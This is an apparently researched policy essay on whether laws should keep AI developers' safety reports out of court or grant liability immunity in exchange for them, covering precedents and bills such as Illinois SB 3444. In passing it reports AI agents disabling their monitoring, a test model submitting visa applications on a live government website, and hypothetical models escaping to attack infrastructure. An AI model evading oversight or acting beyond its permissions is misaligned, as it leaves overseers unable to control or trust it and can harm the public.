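Inadmissibility keeps a safety report away from the jury, while privilege lets the company refuse to hand it over at all. Use immunity comes from criminal law, where prosecutors who force a witness to talk may not use her words against her. When it is applied to companies, it usually binds only the government. A "not an admission" clause provides only that filing a report does not concede fault.

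| Protection | Can the families' lawyers read the report? | Can their jury hear it? | Can they still prove what happened in March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadmissibility | Yes, through discovery | No | Yes, and the report shows them where to look |
| Privilege | No | No | Yes, if they find out about the test some other way |
| Use immunity against the government | Yes, unless another rule prevents it | Yes | Yes |
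| "Not an admission" | Yes | Yes, with the company's explanation of why it filed | Yes |

None of the four makes the March test itself secret. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* (1981) that attorney–client privilege covers communications but not the facts in them, and most safety privileges work the same way. An engineer who saw the model switch off its monitoring must still say so if asked under oath.

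This distinction works better for events than for beliefs. A test leaves logs, but an executive's estimate that disaster has a 1% chance may exist only in the document that states it.

Confidentiality is a separate protection. SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption alone does not stop a victim from demanding the company's own copy in discovery.

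### Repairs, crashes and dangerous roads

The most familiar American rule is Federal Rule of Evidence 407. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim cannot use the change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. She can use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that the precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that it was. The rule's drafters did not want to discourage people from making things safer.

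Rule 407 would do little for candor about AI. It covers only measures taken after the injury, so it does not protect a warning issued before a disaster. Several federal appeals courts have also held that it does not protect the investigation that led to a repair. A developer could add a safeguard after an injury without creating evidence of fault, but the memo explaining why the old safeguard failed could still be shown to the jury.

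Aviation law limits the use of crash investigation reports in lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and determines their probable cause. Under the U.S. Code, no part of a Board report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" that arises from a matter in the report. The Board's regulation applies this ban more narrowly than the wording suggests. It covers the report on probable cause but not the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. Alan Armstrong Law contrasts the regulation with the statute, which it stresses is unambiguous. CSH Law's note *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* concludes that, at most, the factual portions are admissible.

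Courts can be strict about the rest. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal judge in Washington State struck a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. So a victim's expert may have to reach the same conclusion independently from the wreckage, flight data and witnesses, which is often possible because a public agency has gathered many of the facts. But the statute does not protect an airline's own safety memos, which are more like an AI company's risk assessment than a Board report is.

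Congress did protect defendants' own assessments of dangerous roads. In the 1970s it offered states money to fix hazardous sites if they first surveyed and ranked them. States objected that the surveys would give accident victims a list of hazards the government had known about. In 1987 Congress made the surveys inadmissible, and it later exempted them from discovery as well.

*Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) tested that privilege. Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a 1996 collision at an intersection in Washington State that the county had already asked for federal money to improve. The county refused to give her husband its records of earlier accidents there. The Supreme Court upheld the statute unanimously, reasoning that Congress could expect franker record-keeping to make roads safer. But it read the privilege narrowly. The public works department could withhold the accident reports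 it had collected for the funding program, but the sheriff could not withhold the same reports because he had gathered them for police work.

The county's position was close to a frontier developer's. It had identified a danger and put it in writing but had not yet fixed it when someone died. The privilege was tolerable partly because the sheriff had another set of the records. In an AI case there may be no second set, because the developer often holds the only logs.

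### Confidential reports and self-tests

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a Virginia mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year.

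Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot can send NASA an account of a mistake. NASA removes the identifying details and returns a receipt. If the FAA later finds a violation, a pilot who filed within ten days can show the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. It binds only the FAA, so an injured passenger can still sue. Removing names would protect an AI company much less than it protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, because only a handful of developers could have filed an anonymous report about a frontier model.

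The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a stronger privilege. A hospital can analyze a medical error, send the analysis to a registered patient safety organization and withhold it from victims in state and federal courts, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The privilege never covers the patient's medical record or information that exists separately from the reporting system. A family can therefore use the chart to prove that a nurse gave the wrong dose, but cannot read the hospital's analysis of why its procedures failed.

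Congress attached more conditions to its 1996 privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. A bank might send testers of different races with similar finances and compare how its staff treat them. It can keep the results from regulators and rejected applicants only if it is correcting any likely violation it found. It loses the privilege if it publishes the results or cites them in its defense. Regulators and applicants can still obtain its ordinary loan files.

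That privilege encourages a company to find out the truth but not to share it. An AI developer under the same rule could run frightening tests in private without creating evidence, but it would lose the protection once it published the results in a safety report.

### Disclosures that anyone can read

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 is the closest precedent for published warnings. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and nobody was sure what would fail when 1999 ended. Companies hesitated to describe their problems for fear of lawsuits. Congress let them label a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure." Anyone could still read the statement, but an opponent in a lawsuit generally could not use it against the company to prove that what it said was true.

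Copying that wording directly might fail for AI. Victims of a disaster would want to use a developer's warning to prove that the developer knew the model was dangerous. They would not always need it to prove the danger itself, since the disaster would show that. Evidence law treats these as separate purposes, so a bar on using a statement to prove its truth may still allow its use to prove knowledge.

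The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity protects much less. It requires companies in important sectors to give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Under the directive, the "mere act of notification" must not increase the company's liability. This prevents anyone from treating the notification itself as a sign of fault, but it does not keep its contents out of court.

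### Whether protected people speak more freely

In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety problems, promised them confidentiality and stopped punishing them for what they reported. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) records that the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. There was no comparison group, and the new duty to report must explain part of the increase, but a jump that large is hard to attribute to chance. The American system has collected about two million reports since 1976, but nobody knows how many pilots would have sent without its waiver of penalties.

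Both programs protected individuals from losing their licenses or jobs, but neither kept a company's statements out of a damages suit. They are therefore better evidence about employees' candor than about candor in corporate safety reports.

The best figures on the hospital privilege measure participation. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2019 that 59% of acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, but that figure doesn't show whether their staff wrote franker reports. There are no comparable measurements for the rules on repairs, NTSB reports, road surveys, lenders' self-tests and the year 2000 problem, or for NIS2, so the case for them rests on a plausible prediction about how people will behave.

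Researchers have studied apologies by doctors more carefully. PSNet's *"Sorry" is never enough* (2019), a summary from a US health agency, counts 38 states and the District of Columbia with laws to keep doctors' apologies out of malpractice trials. Most protect only expressions of sympathy such as "I'm sorry this happened," while a few also cover "I made a mistake." Early studies of the laws' effect on lawsuits had mixed results. The law firm BLG (2019) notes that these studies relied on public data that left out some claims, including those that ended without a payment.

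*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used a national insurer's records, which included those claims. It followed 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty for eight years and compared outcomes as states adopted apology laws at different times. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws did not substantially change the chance of a claim or the average payment. For other doctors, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

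The likely reason is that a surgical patient often knows that something went wrong, while a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may learn it only from the apology. The jury never hears the apology, but the patient now knows there may be grounds to sue. McMichael and colleagues measured lawsuits but did not count apologies, so their study does not show whether doctors became more candid. A frontier AI developer is more like the doctor who missed the diagnosis, because outsiders may learn that its model caused harm only if the developer tells them. Its lawyers could reasonably advise silence even if no jury would see the disclosure.

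In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors, apologizing, and offering compensation when they judged the care unreasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. After the program began, new claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

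The hospitals did all this before Michigan adopted an apology law in 2011. They lowered the financial cost of candor by paying the claims they thought they deserved to lose.

Later studies support a more modest version of the result. Lambert and colleagues (2016) followed a similar program at the University of Illinois hospital over 12 years and found that staff incident reports, a measure of candor within the hospital, nearly doubled while claims halved. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had programs with similar hospitals that did not. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the four and got worse at none. These programs combined disclosure, investigation and payment, so none of the studies isolates the effect of a rule of evidence.

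An AI company could copy the Michigan approach for ordinary harms, such as a break-in by one of its agents, but not for a catastrophe if the compensation would exceed everything it owned.

### Proposals for AI

The industry has asked for this kind of protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will expose them to penalties or legal liability. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would all benefit from less liability, so the statement is better evidence of what they want than of how they behave.

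Independent proposals often borrow from aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to the EU's aviation rules, which require reports but remove names from them and avoid punishing the people who report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends piloting such protections.

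A bill in Congress goes furthest in turning the idea into legal text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give designated developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model evading oversight, and about some dangerous capabilities and near misses. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Its protections closely follow those in a 2022 statute on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and they combine several of the devices above:

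- Neither the report nor material created "for the sole purpose" of preparing it may be evidence, subject to discovery or otherwise used against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case.
- Sending the report does not waive attorney–client privilege or trade-secret protection.
- No federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies may still use it to prevent or respond to a danger.
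- The developer remains liable for the underlying incident if someone can prove the case from information "obtained independently of the report."

That last phrase could cause most of the problems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Suppose the department had learned about the applications only from such a report, and had then found them in its own server logs. The logs existed independently of the report, but the department searched them because of it. If a court treated the logs as tainted, a company could keep evidence held by others out of court by reporting first. A better draft would protect the report's words and state that records which already existed remain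 usable, regardless of why anyone looked for them.

A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also require confidential incident reports, but its reporting provisions do not bar using them as evidence. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. A developer that feared a lawsuit like California's would probably write very different reports under the two bills.

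The White House has moved from threats toward leniency. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A month later the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on the news page of Emergent, a software vendor. Officials reportedly worried that existing enforcement standards had a chilling effect. Such guidance may restrain federal agencies, but it can't stop a victim or a state from suing.

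Private schemes have the same limit. More than 120 organizations back SAFE, a proposed incident-reporting framework for AI agents, but TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that it offers no legal safe harbor. Its members cannot create one by agreement, because a contract among companies does not bind the people their models injure.

### A model clause and three disclosures

A legislature could combine the better parts of these rules in a clause like this:

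1. No party may use a safety disclosure against the developer that made it to prove negligence, knowledge of a danger or grounds for punitive damages. Confidential disclosures are also exempt from discovery.
2. A safety disclosure is a written incident report or risk assessment that the developer files with the government, or publishes under a label invoking this clause. Drafts written only for that purpose count as part of it.
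3. Logs, test results, emails and other records made for any other purpose stay available, even if someone found them because of the disclosure. Witnesses must answer questions about facts they know.
4. The developer loses the protection if it knew the disclosure was false, relies on it in its own defense or fails to preserve the underlying records. The clause does not apply to a claim that the disclosure itself deceived someone.

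It leaves out the lenders' condition that the company must be correcting the problem. A bank can usually show that it changed a lending practice. After an AI disaster, the main question in the negligence case would be whether the developer did enough about a known danger, and with the lenders' condition, a judge would have to answer that question to decide whether the jury could see the report.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and California cited the report in its complaint the next month. If OpenAI had published the report under the label, the attorney general could not have used it to prove that the company knew of a danger. He could have demanded the logs and questioned the engineers instead, and he could still have sued over reassurances he considered false.

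OpenAI would also have had to choose whether to use its published reports at trial. They are some of its best evidence of care, but under the fourth part of the clause, showing them to the jury would have let the state use them too. The clause would therefore most help a company whose reports made its conduct look worse than it was.

The clause's main advantage over a privilege is that the public would still learn about the incident. But as with the doctors' apologies, future plaintiffs would learn from the report that they might have a case and which records to request. The clause might lead a company to describe a failure more plainly, but is less likely to lead it to reveal one that nobody else has noticed.

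The clause removes more of the danger when a developer reports confidentially to a regulator, because victims' lawyers never see the report. The developer could give its honest estimate and admit what it does not understand, and the regulator could act on both. But victims can still obtain the engineers' internal messages. An engineer who diagnoses a failure so that colleagues can fix it is not writing "only" for the regulator, so her analysis is not protected, and she has as much reason as before to phone a colleague instead of writing it down.

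If only the report were protected, people would, oddly, write more frankly in it than in the emails behind it. Protecting the emails too would encourage candor among the people who can fix the model, where it probably does the most good, but it would also hide nearly all the evidence that victims need.

A chief executive might say on a podcast that there is a 1% chance the company's next model causes a disaster. If it does, the victims can play the recording to the jury, because the clause covers only labeled written disclosures. A legislature could extend the clause to interviews, but an executive can mix warnings with salesmanship in a single answer, and a judge would have to separate them sentence by sentence. The extended clause would also keep out a boast that the company had considered the danger and decided to go ahead anyway, which is the kind of evidence that supports punitive damages.

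Existing law already partly protects vaguer remarks. A judge may exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, and "AI could end humanity" proves little about why a particular model attacked a particular hospital. A company that wanted more protection could put the estimate in a labeled report and have the executive refer listeners to it. The interview would be less interesting, but the public would still have the estimate.

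Even then, the victims' lawyer could call the executive as a witness and ask how likely she thought a disaster was. If she must answer, the clause gives her report some protection but leaves her beliefs open to questioning, so a cautious executive may still avoid forming an estimate. If she can refuse, the victims could lose their only direct proof that the company consciously accepted the danger. Requiring her to answer still seems preferable, because an executive's state of mind is what separates a mistake from recklessness.

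### Moving bad facts into the protected channel

Companies can abuse such a rule by putting everything embarrassing into a protected report and then telling the court that the facts are privileged. Meta's lawyers suggested a similar use of attorney–client privilege for sensitive research. Hospitals have tried it with the 2005 act. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a Florida hospital argued that incident reports it was required to keep under state law were privileged because it had placed them in its patient safety system. Florida's supreme court disagreed and let the patient's family have them.

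The "sole purpose" test in Moran's bill and the word "only" in the model clause guard against this, but they work only if other records are kept. A developer that logs little and writes its one full account for the regulator leaves victims with almost no evidence, without breaking the rule. Any law that keeps AI safety disclosures out of evidence therefore needs to list the records developers must preserve. SAFE's list includes prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. GovAI also wants the law to specify what developers must keep.

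Some proposals would deny protection to the worst offenders. The advocacy group AI-4-H (2026) would protect compliant reports and shield companies that promptly disclose their own incidents from enforcement, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing. But a company writing a report can't be sure that a court won't later find it grossly negligent. If the exception also removed the evidence protection, that protection would be least reliable for the most alarming findings. It would be safer to keep the report out of evidence even in these cases and use other evidence to punish gross negligence.

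### What victims would lose

The more serious objection is that the company's own disclosure may be the best evidence the victims have. Air-crash victims can use flight data and the factual findings of public investigators. Victims of an AI disaster would depend more on the company, because it controls the model and, as Ramakrishnan notes, independent experts may be scarce.

The size of the loss depends on what else they can prove. Imagine a disaster that would do $10 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening, caused by a developer that can pay in full. If the victims would win 70% of the time using its disclosure, they go uncompensated 30% of the time, so their expected uncompensated loss is

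0.01 × 0.30 × $10 billion = $30 million.

If the evidence bar cuts their chance of winning to 50%, extra candor must reduce the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.6% to keep that loss at $30 million. If good logs and witnesses keep their chance of winning at 65%, a reduction to about 0.86% is enough. The figures are invented, but they show how much preserving the underlying records matters. The calculation leaves out that compensation cannot undo a death, which makes prevention worth more, and that a developer that expects to lose fewer lawsuits may spend less on safety.

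The calculation assumes that the company would have made the disclosure anyway. If fear of liability would have kept the company from writing the document, victims lose nothing when courts exclude it. A bar on using disclosures as evidence is therefore easiest to defend when they are voluntary. Where a statute already compels a report, the bar can only make the report more candid, and victims lose evidence they would otherwise have had.

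Legislators could make up for much of the loss by separating facts from conclusions, as the NTSB does. An independent investigator could examine the logs after a serious incident and publish a factual account that both sides may use in court, while the developer's own analysis stays out. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, though mainly so that other developers can learn from them. Victims would have a neutral account of what the model did, but they would still have to prove what its makers had expected.

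## Immunity from lawsuits in return for published safety reports

A rule that only keeps a safety report from the jury still lets victims sue. Some legislators have proposed going much further, so that a company that publishes certain safety documents would not have to pay for certain harms. The clearest example is Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026 and which stalled in committee that May. The bill would have made many ordinary admissions safer, but a company could have lost its immunity because of its frankest statements about grave danger.

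### What SB 3444 offered

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled." It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The attack on Hugging Face might count as a model acting alone, but the shield would have covered it only if the damage had reached $1 billion.

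The bill therefore protected developers from the largest claims and left them exposed to smaller ones. Suppose courts award $10 million for each death. A careless developer whose model killed 99 people would owe $990 million, but if the model killed 100 and the developer had met the conditions, it would owe nothing. Developers would have the least financial reason to spend money on preventing the worst disasters.

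Anyone who had trained, or started training, a frontier model was eligible for the immunity. A model qualified as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 53, or if the computing cost more than $100 million.

To earn immunity, a developer had to publish two documents on its website. The first was a safety and security protocol, with a "high-level summary" of matters such as how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would count as dangerous, and how it protects and monitors its models. The second was a transparency report, due when the model was released, which had to name the model, summarize the results of its safety assessments, and describe what the developer did about any risks it found. The developer could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

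The developer also had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Under that wording, a developer that promised to monitor its model after release and then stopped might have kept its immunity.

Finally, the developer lost its immunity if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Most of the bill's effect on candor comes from this condition.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's failure

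Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for the bill. According to PPC Land (2026), she argued that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" could create friction without making people much safer, and that state laws should lead toward a federal system. A spokesperson added that OpenAI liked approaches that reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. These arguments support uniform rules and wide access, but they don't explain why victims should lose their claims. OpenAI did not argue that immunity would make safety reports more candid.

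Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That is a slight exaggeration, since reckless developers would have stayed liable.

Gabriel Weil, who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the immunity bill gave "near total protection" in return for "a very weak requirement." He also argued that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about extreme risks. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the recklessness test. She said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove that a company did something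 involving AI intentionally.

By April even Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would contain sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land. The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22.

OpenAI had changed its position about a week earlier. In written testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said that OpenAI had been silent about that provision and that some people had mistaken its silence for endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the point of the bill and the publication rules were conditions for receiving it. Cunningham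 had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI."

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and pay for independent audits. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, and the governor signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The law also has a "safe harbor", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a way to comply by meeting a substantially equivalent standard, which is different from immunity from victims' lawsuits.

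### How a recklessness exception can punish candor

SB 3444 did not define recklessness. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines it with two conditions. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in her position. She must also skip a precaution so easy, compared with the size of the risk, that skipping it shows indifference.

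A company can lose a negligence lawsuit because it should have known about a danger. To prove recklessness, victims usually need evidence of what the company did know, and the best evidence is often what its people wrote or said. In California, victims have to prove something similar only to get punitive damages, whereas under SB 3444 they would have had to prove recklessness to get any damages.

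An example with invented figures shows how this changes the cost of putting a danger in writing. Suppose a model causes $10 billion in harm, and the developer's files may or may not contain a frank document about the danger.

| | Victims' chance of winning without the document | With the document | What the document adds to expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 50% | 70% | $2 billion |
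| SB 3444 | 5% | 40% | $3.5 billion |

The shield lowers the developer's expected damages from $7 billion to $4 billion if the document is in its files, and from $5 billion to $500 million if it isn't. But the document now adds $3.5 billion to expected damages, up from $2 billion, so a lawyer would have a stronger reason to advise against writing it.

The result depends on how readily courts would treat a frank document as proof of recklessness. If the document raised the victims' chance of winning under SB 3444 to only 20%, it would add $1.5 billion to expected liability. That is less than it would add under ordinary negligence, so the immunity would make candor safer.

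Suppose a developer writes, "The model can help people make a pathogen. We added filters, but they don't stop every attempt." In a negligence case, this admission could help persuade a jury that the filters were inadequate. But it doesn't show indifference, so the developer would probably have kept its immunity under SB 3444. Safety reports contain many admissions like this one.

The shield would have given much less protection to a company whose memo read, "A better filter is cheap and would probably work, but we're releasing without it because a competitor launches on Monday." That company deserves to lose because of its decision, not because it wrote the memo. Yet a company that made the same decision over the phone would have had a good chance of keeping its immunity.

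The hardest statements to classify are estimates of large risks that have no easy remedy. If a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe from the next model at 10%, and the only effective precaution is not to release it, releasing it may not be reckless under the *Restatement* test because the precaution is very costly. A jury that has just heard about thousands of deaths might disagree. No lawyer could promise which view would prevail, so the safest advice would be to leave the number out.

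The bill granted no immunity in return for interviews, confidential reports to regulators or engineers' messages, but victims could have used all of them to prove recklessness. The engineers' messages would have been the most damaging evidence, because they tend to be the most specific. An engineer would have had more reason than before to keep her doubts off the record, even if her company's published report became slightly more candid.

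### Whether a vague report would have been enough

SB 3444 did not require developers to publish their findings. A developer whose lawyers advised silence could have given up the bill's immunity instead. Few developers would turn down protection from claims that might bankrupt them, so the pressure to publish would have been strong. But the bill also offered several ways to get immunity without a new report.

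A developer could skip both documents if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or critical risk between a new model and one it had already evaluated. A researcher who warned that the new model seemed more dangerous would have created evidence that the developer foresaw such a difference. So this exemption, too, discouraged developers from looking closely and writing down the result.

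A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to test its models. It still had to have "produced" a protocol similar to the one in the bill, but the text does not mention publishing it. A federal agreement had to let the government release information from its evaluations of publicly available models, but the agency would have decided how much to release.

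Compliance with another state's similar law counted as compliance with the Illinois bill, so a developer that obeyed SB 53 might have received immunity in Illinois for documents it had to publish anyway.

Even a developer that did write a new report could have said very little. Imagine that two companies get the same alarming test results. One publishes this:

> With the model's help, the share of untrained volunteers who could plan a dangerous step in making a pathogen rose from 5% to 30%. Our filter blocks 19 of 20 such requests, but a determined user could probably get past it.

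The other publishes this:

> We assessed biological risks under our protocol. Some had increased, and we strengthened our safeguards before release.

Both reports summarize the results and the steps taken, as the bill required. But the first report's numbers and its remark about a determined user would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of a grave danger, while the second report would give her almost no evidence of that.

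A judge might decide that a summary without the main finding does not count as a summary of the results. The second company would then lose all its immunity, and that risk would push a careful lawyer to include some detail. But the phrase "high-level summary" in the rules for the protocol suggests that the drafters did not expect much detail. The bill's ban on false or misleading statements would not have helped either, because it covered only the certificate that a developer had to file with the attorney general if it chose the federal route.

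The protocol had a similar problem. Developers had to follow what they published, so they could have lost their immunity by breaking a firm promise such as "we will not release a model that reaches this threshold." The bill required only an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer "may take," which would be very hard to violate.

Victims could still have used discovery to obtain the test results behind a vague report. To protect itself fully, the second company would also have had to keep its internal records vague.

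Legislators could fix some of these problems. They could list the findings that every report must contain, such as failed tests and known ways around the safeguards, and forbid redactions that hide them. They could also deny immunity for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care that a court can find without proof of what the company believed. A developer that never ran an obvious test could then lose its immunity, so developers would gain less from staying ignorant. Legislators could also combine immunity with a rule that keeps the report itself out of evidence, although plaintiffs could still use engineers' messages.

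### The RISE Act and California's SB 813

US senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use them to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known failures and limitations. As in SB 3444, a reckless developer would get no protection.

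Lummis asked for more useful disclosures than Cunningham did. Developers may redact trade secrets only if the information is unrelated to safety, and they must explain each redaction in writing. A developer that discovers an important new kind of failure loses its immunity unless it updates its documents within 30 days. This discourages companies from hiding failures they know about. However, the deadline starts only when the company discovers the failure, so a company can avoid having to report failures by not looking for them.

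The RISE Act has little to do with most catastrophic risks. It might cover a dam that collapses because an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation, but it would not cover a model that escapes and attacks a power grid, because that model is not helping a professional serve a client. Congress has not passed the bill. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, noted in April that no federal law settles who is responsible if AI causes a large-scale disaster.

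An early version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve independent private organizations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not pass that year, and California instead enacted SB 53, which offers no such protection.

Certification could encourage a developer to be frank in private, since an inspector can refuse a certificate if the answers are vague, but this works only if inspectors are willing to refuse. If developers can choose among competing inspectors and pay their fees, a strict inspector may lose business to a lenient one. Certification might also leave the public knowing only that a model passed.

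Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticized all proposals of this kind. They argued that it would be historically unusual to give companies a safe harbor in return for measures as light as transparency and third-party checks, and that companies would then have much less reason to take precautions that no rule requires. Even without immunity, courts can already treat good testing and honest reporting as evidence that a company took reasonable care.

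### Defenses for companies that find their own violations

A more modest bargain protects a company from penalties when it discovers its own violation. Texas adopted one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The attorney general cannot win penalties under the act if the company found the violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The protection can also apply if the company learned of the violation through feedback from other people, or through an internal review if it follows a recognized risk-management framework.

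A Texas company that writes "our red team found a violation on March 3" creates evidence for this defense. Under SB 3444's recklessness exception, the same record might have helped to remove the company's liability shield.

But the Texas defense is narrow. It applies only to the attorney general's claims under that act, so a victim could still use the red team's report in a negligence suit. The act mainly bans building or using AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or crime, and does not regulate catastrophic risk in general. The defense also rewards the company for finding the problem without requiring it to tell anyone.

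Texas separately requires the attorney general to notify a company of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. The company can avoid the suit if it fixes the violation and explains in writing, with supporting documents, how it did so. Regulators learn from these explanations only about problems they had already noticed.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, which concerned discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions such as hiring, required more. A company had to discover the violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, fix it, and follow a recognized risk-management framework. The act never took effect in that form because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, as Transformer reported.

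Environmental law offers better evidence. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly (now within 21 days) and correct them. It can still recover whatever money the company saved by breaking the law, and violations that caused serious harm do not qualify. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance. But Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations companies reported were mostly minor and often concerned paperwork.

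AI developers might behave the same way. If a state reduced fines for self-reported violations, it could expect many reports of late filings and fewer of models that had evaded their monitors. SB 53's fines are so small that a discount on them would matter little to a company facing a negligence claim for billions. The discount is still worth having for near misses, where there are no victims to sue and the company can still fix the problem, as it can't after a mass-casualty disaster.

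### What victims lose and what the public learns

Victims of the disasters covered by SB 3444 would often have had nobody else to sue. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) warned that victims go uncompensated if they can sue only "small, hostile actors with limited funds," such as people who used a model to build a weapon. If the model acted alone, there may be no human attacker to sue. Arnold recommended strict liability for many of these harms, the opposite of what Cunningham proposed.

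A fuller bargain might resemble the one for nuclear power. Congress limits what nuclear operators can owe after an accident, but it also regulates them closely, and the operators pay into insurance pools for victims. PPC Land reports that the pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. SB 3444 required no insurance and created no fund, so victims who could not prove recklessness or intent would have received nothing from the developer.

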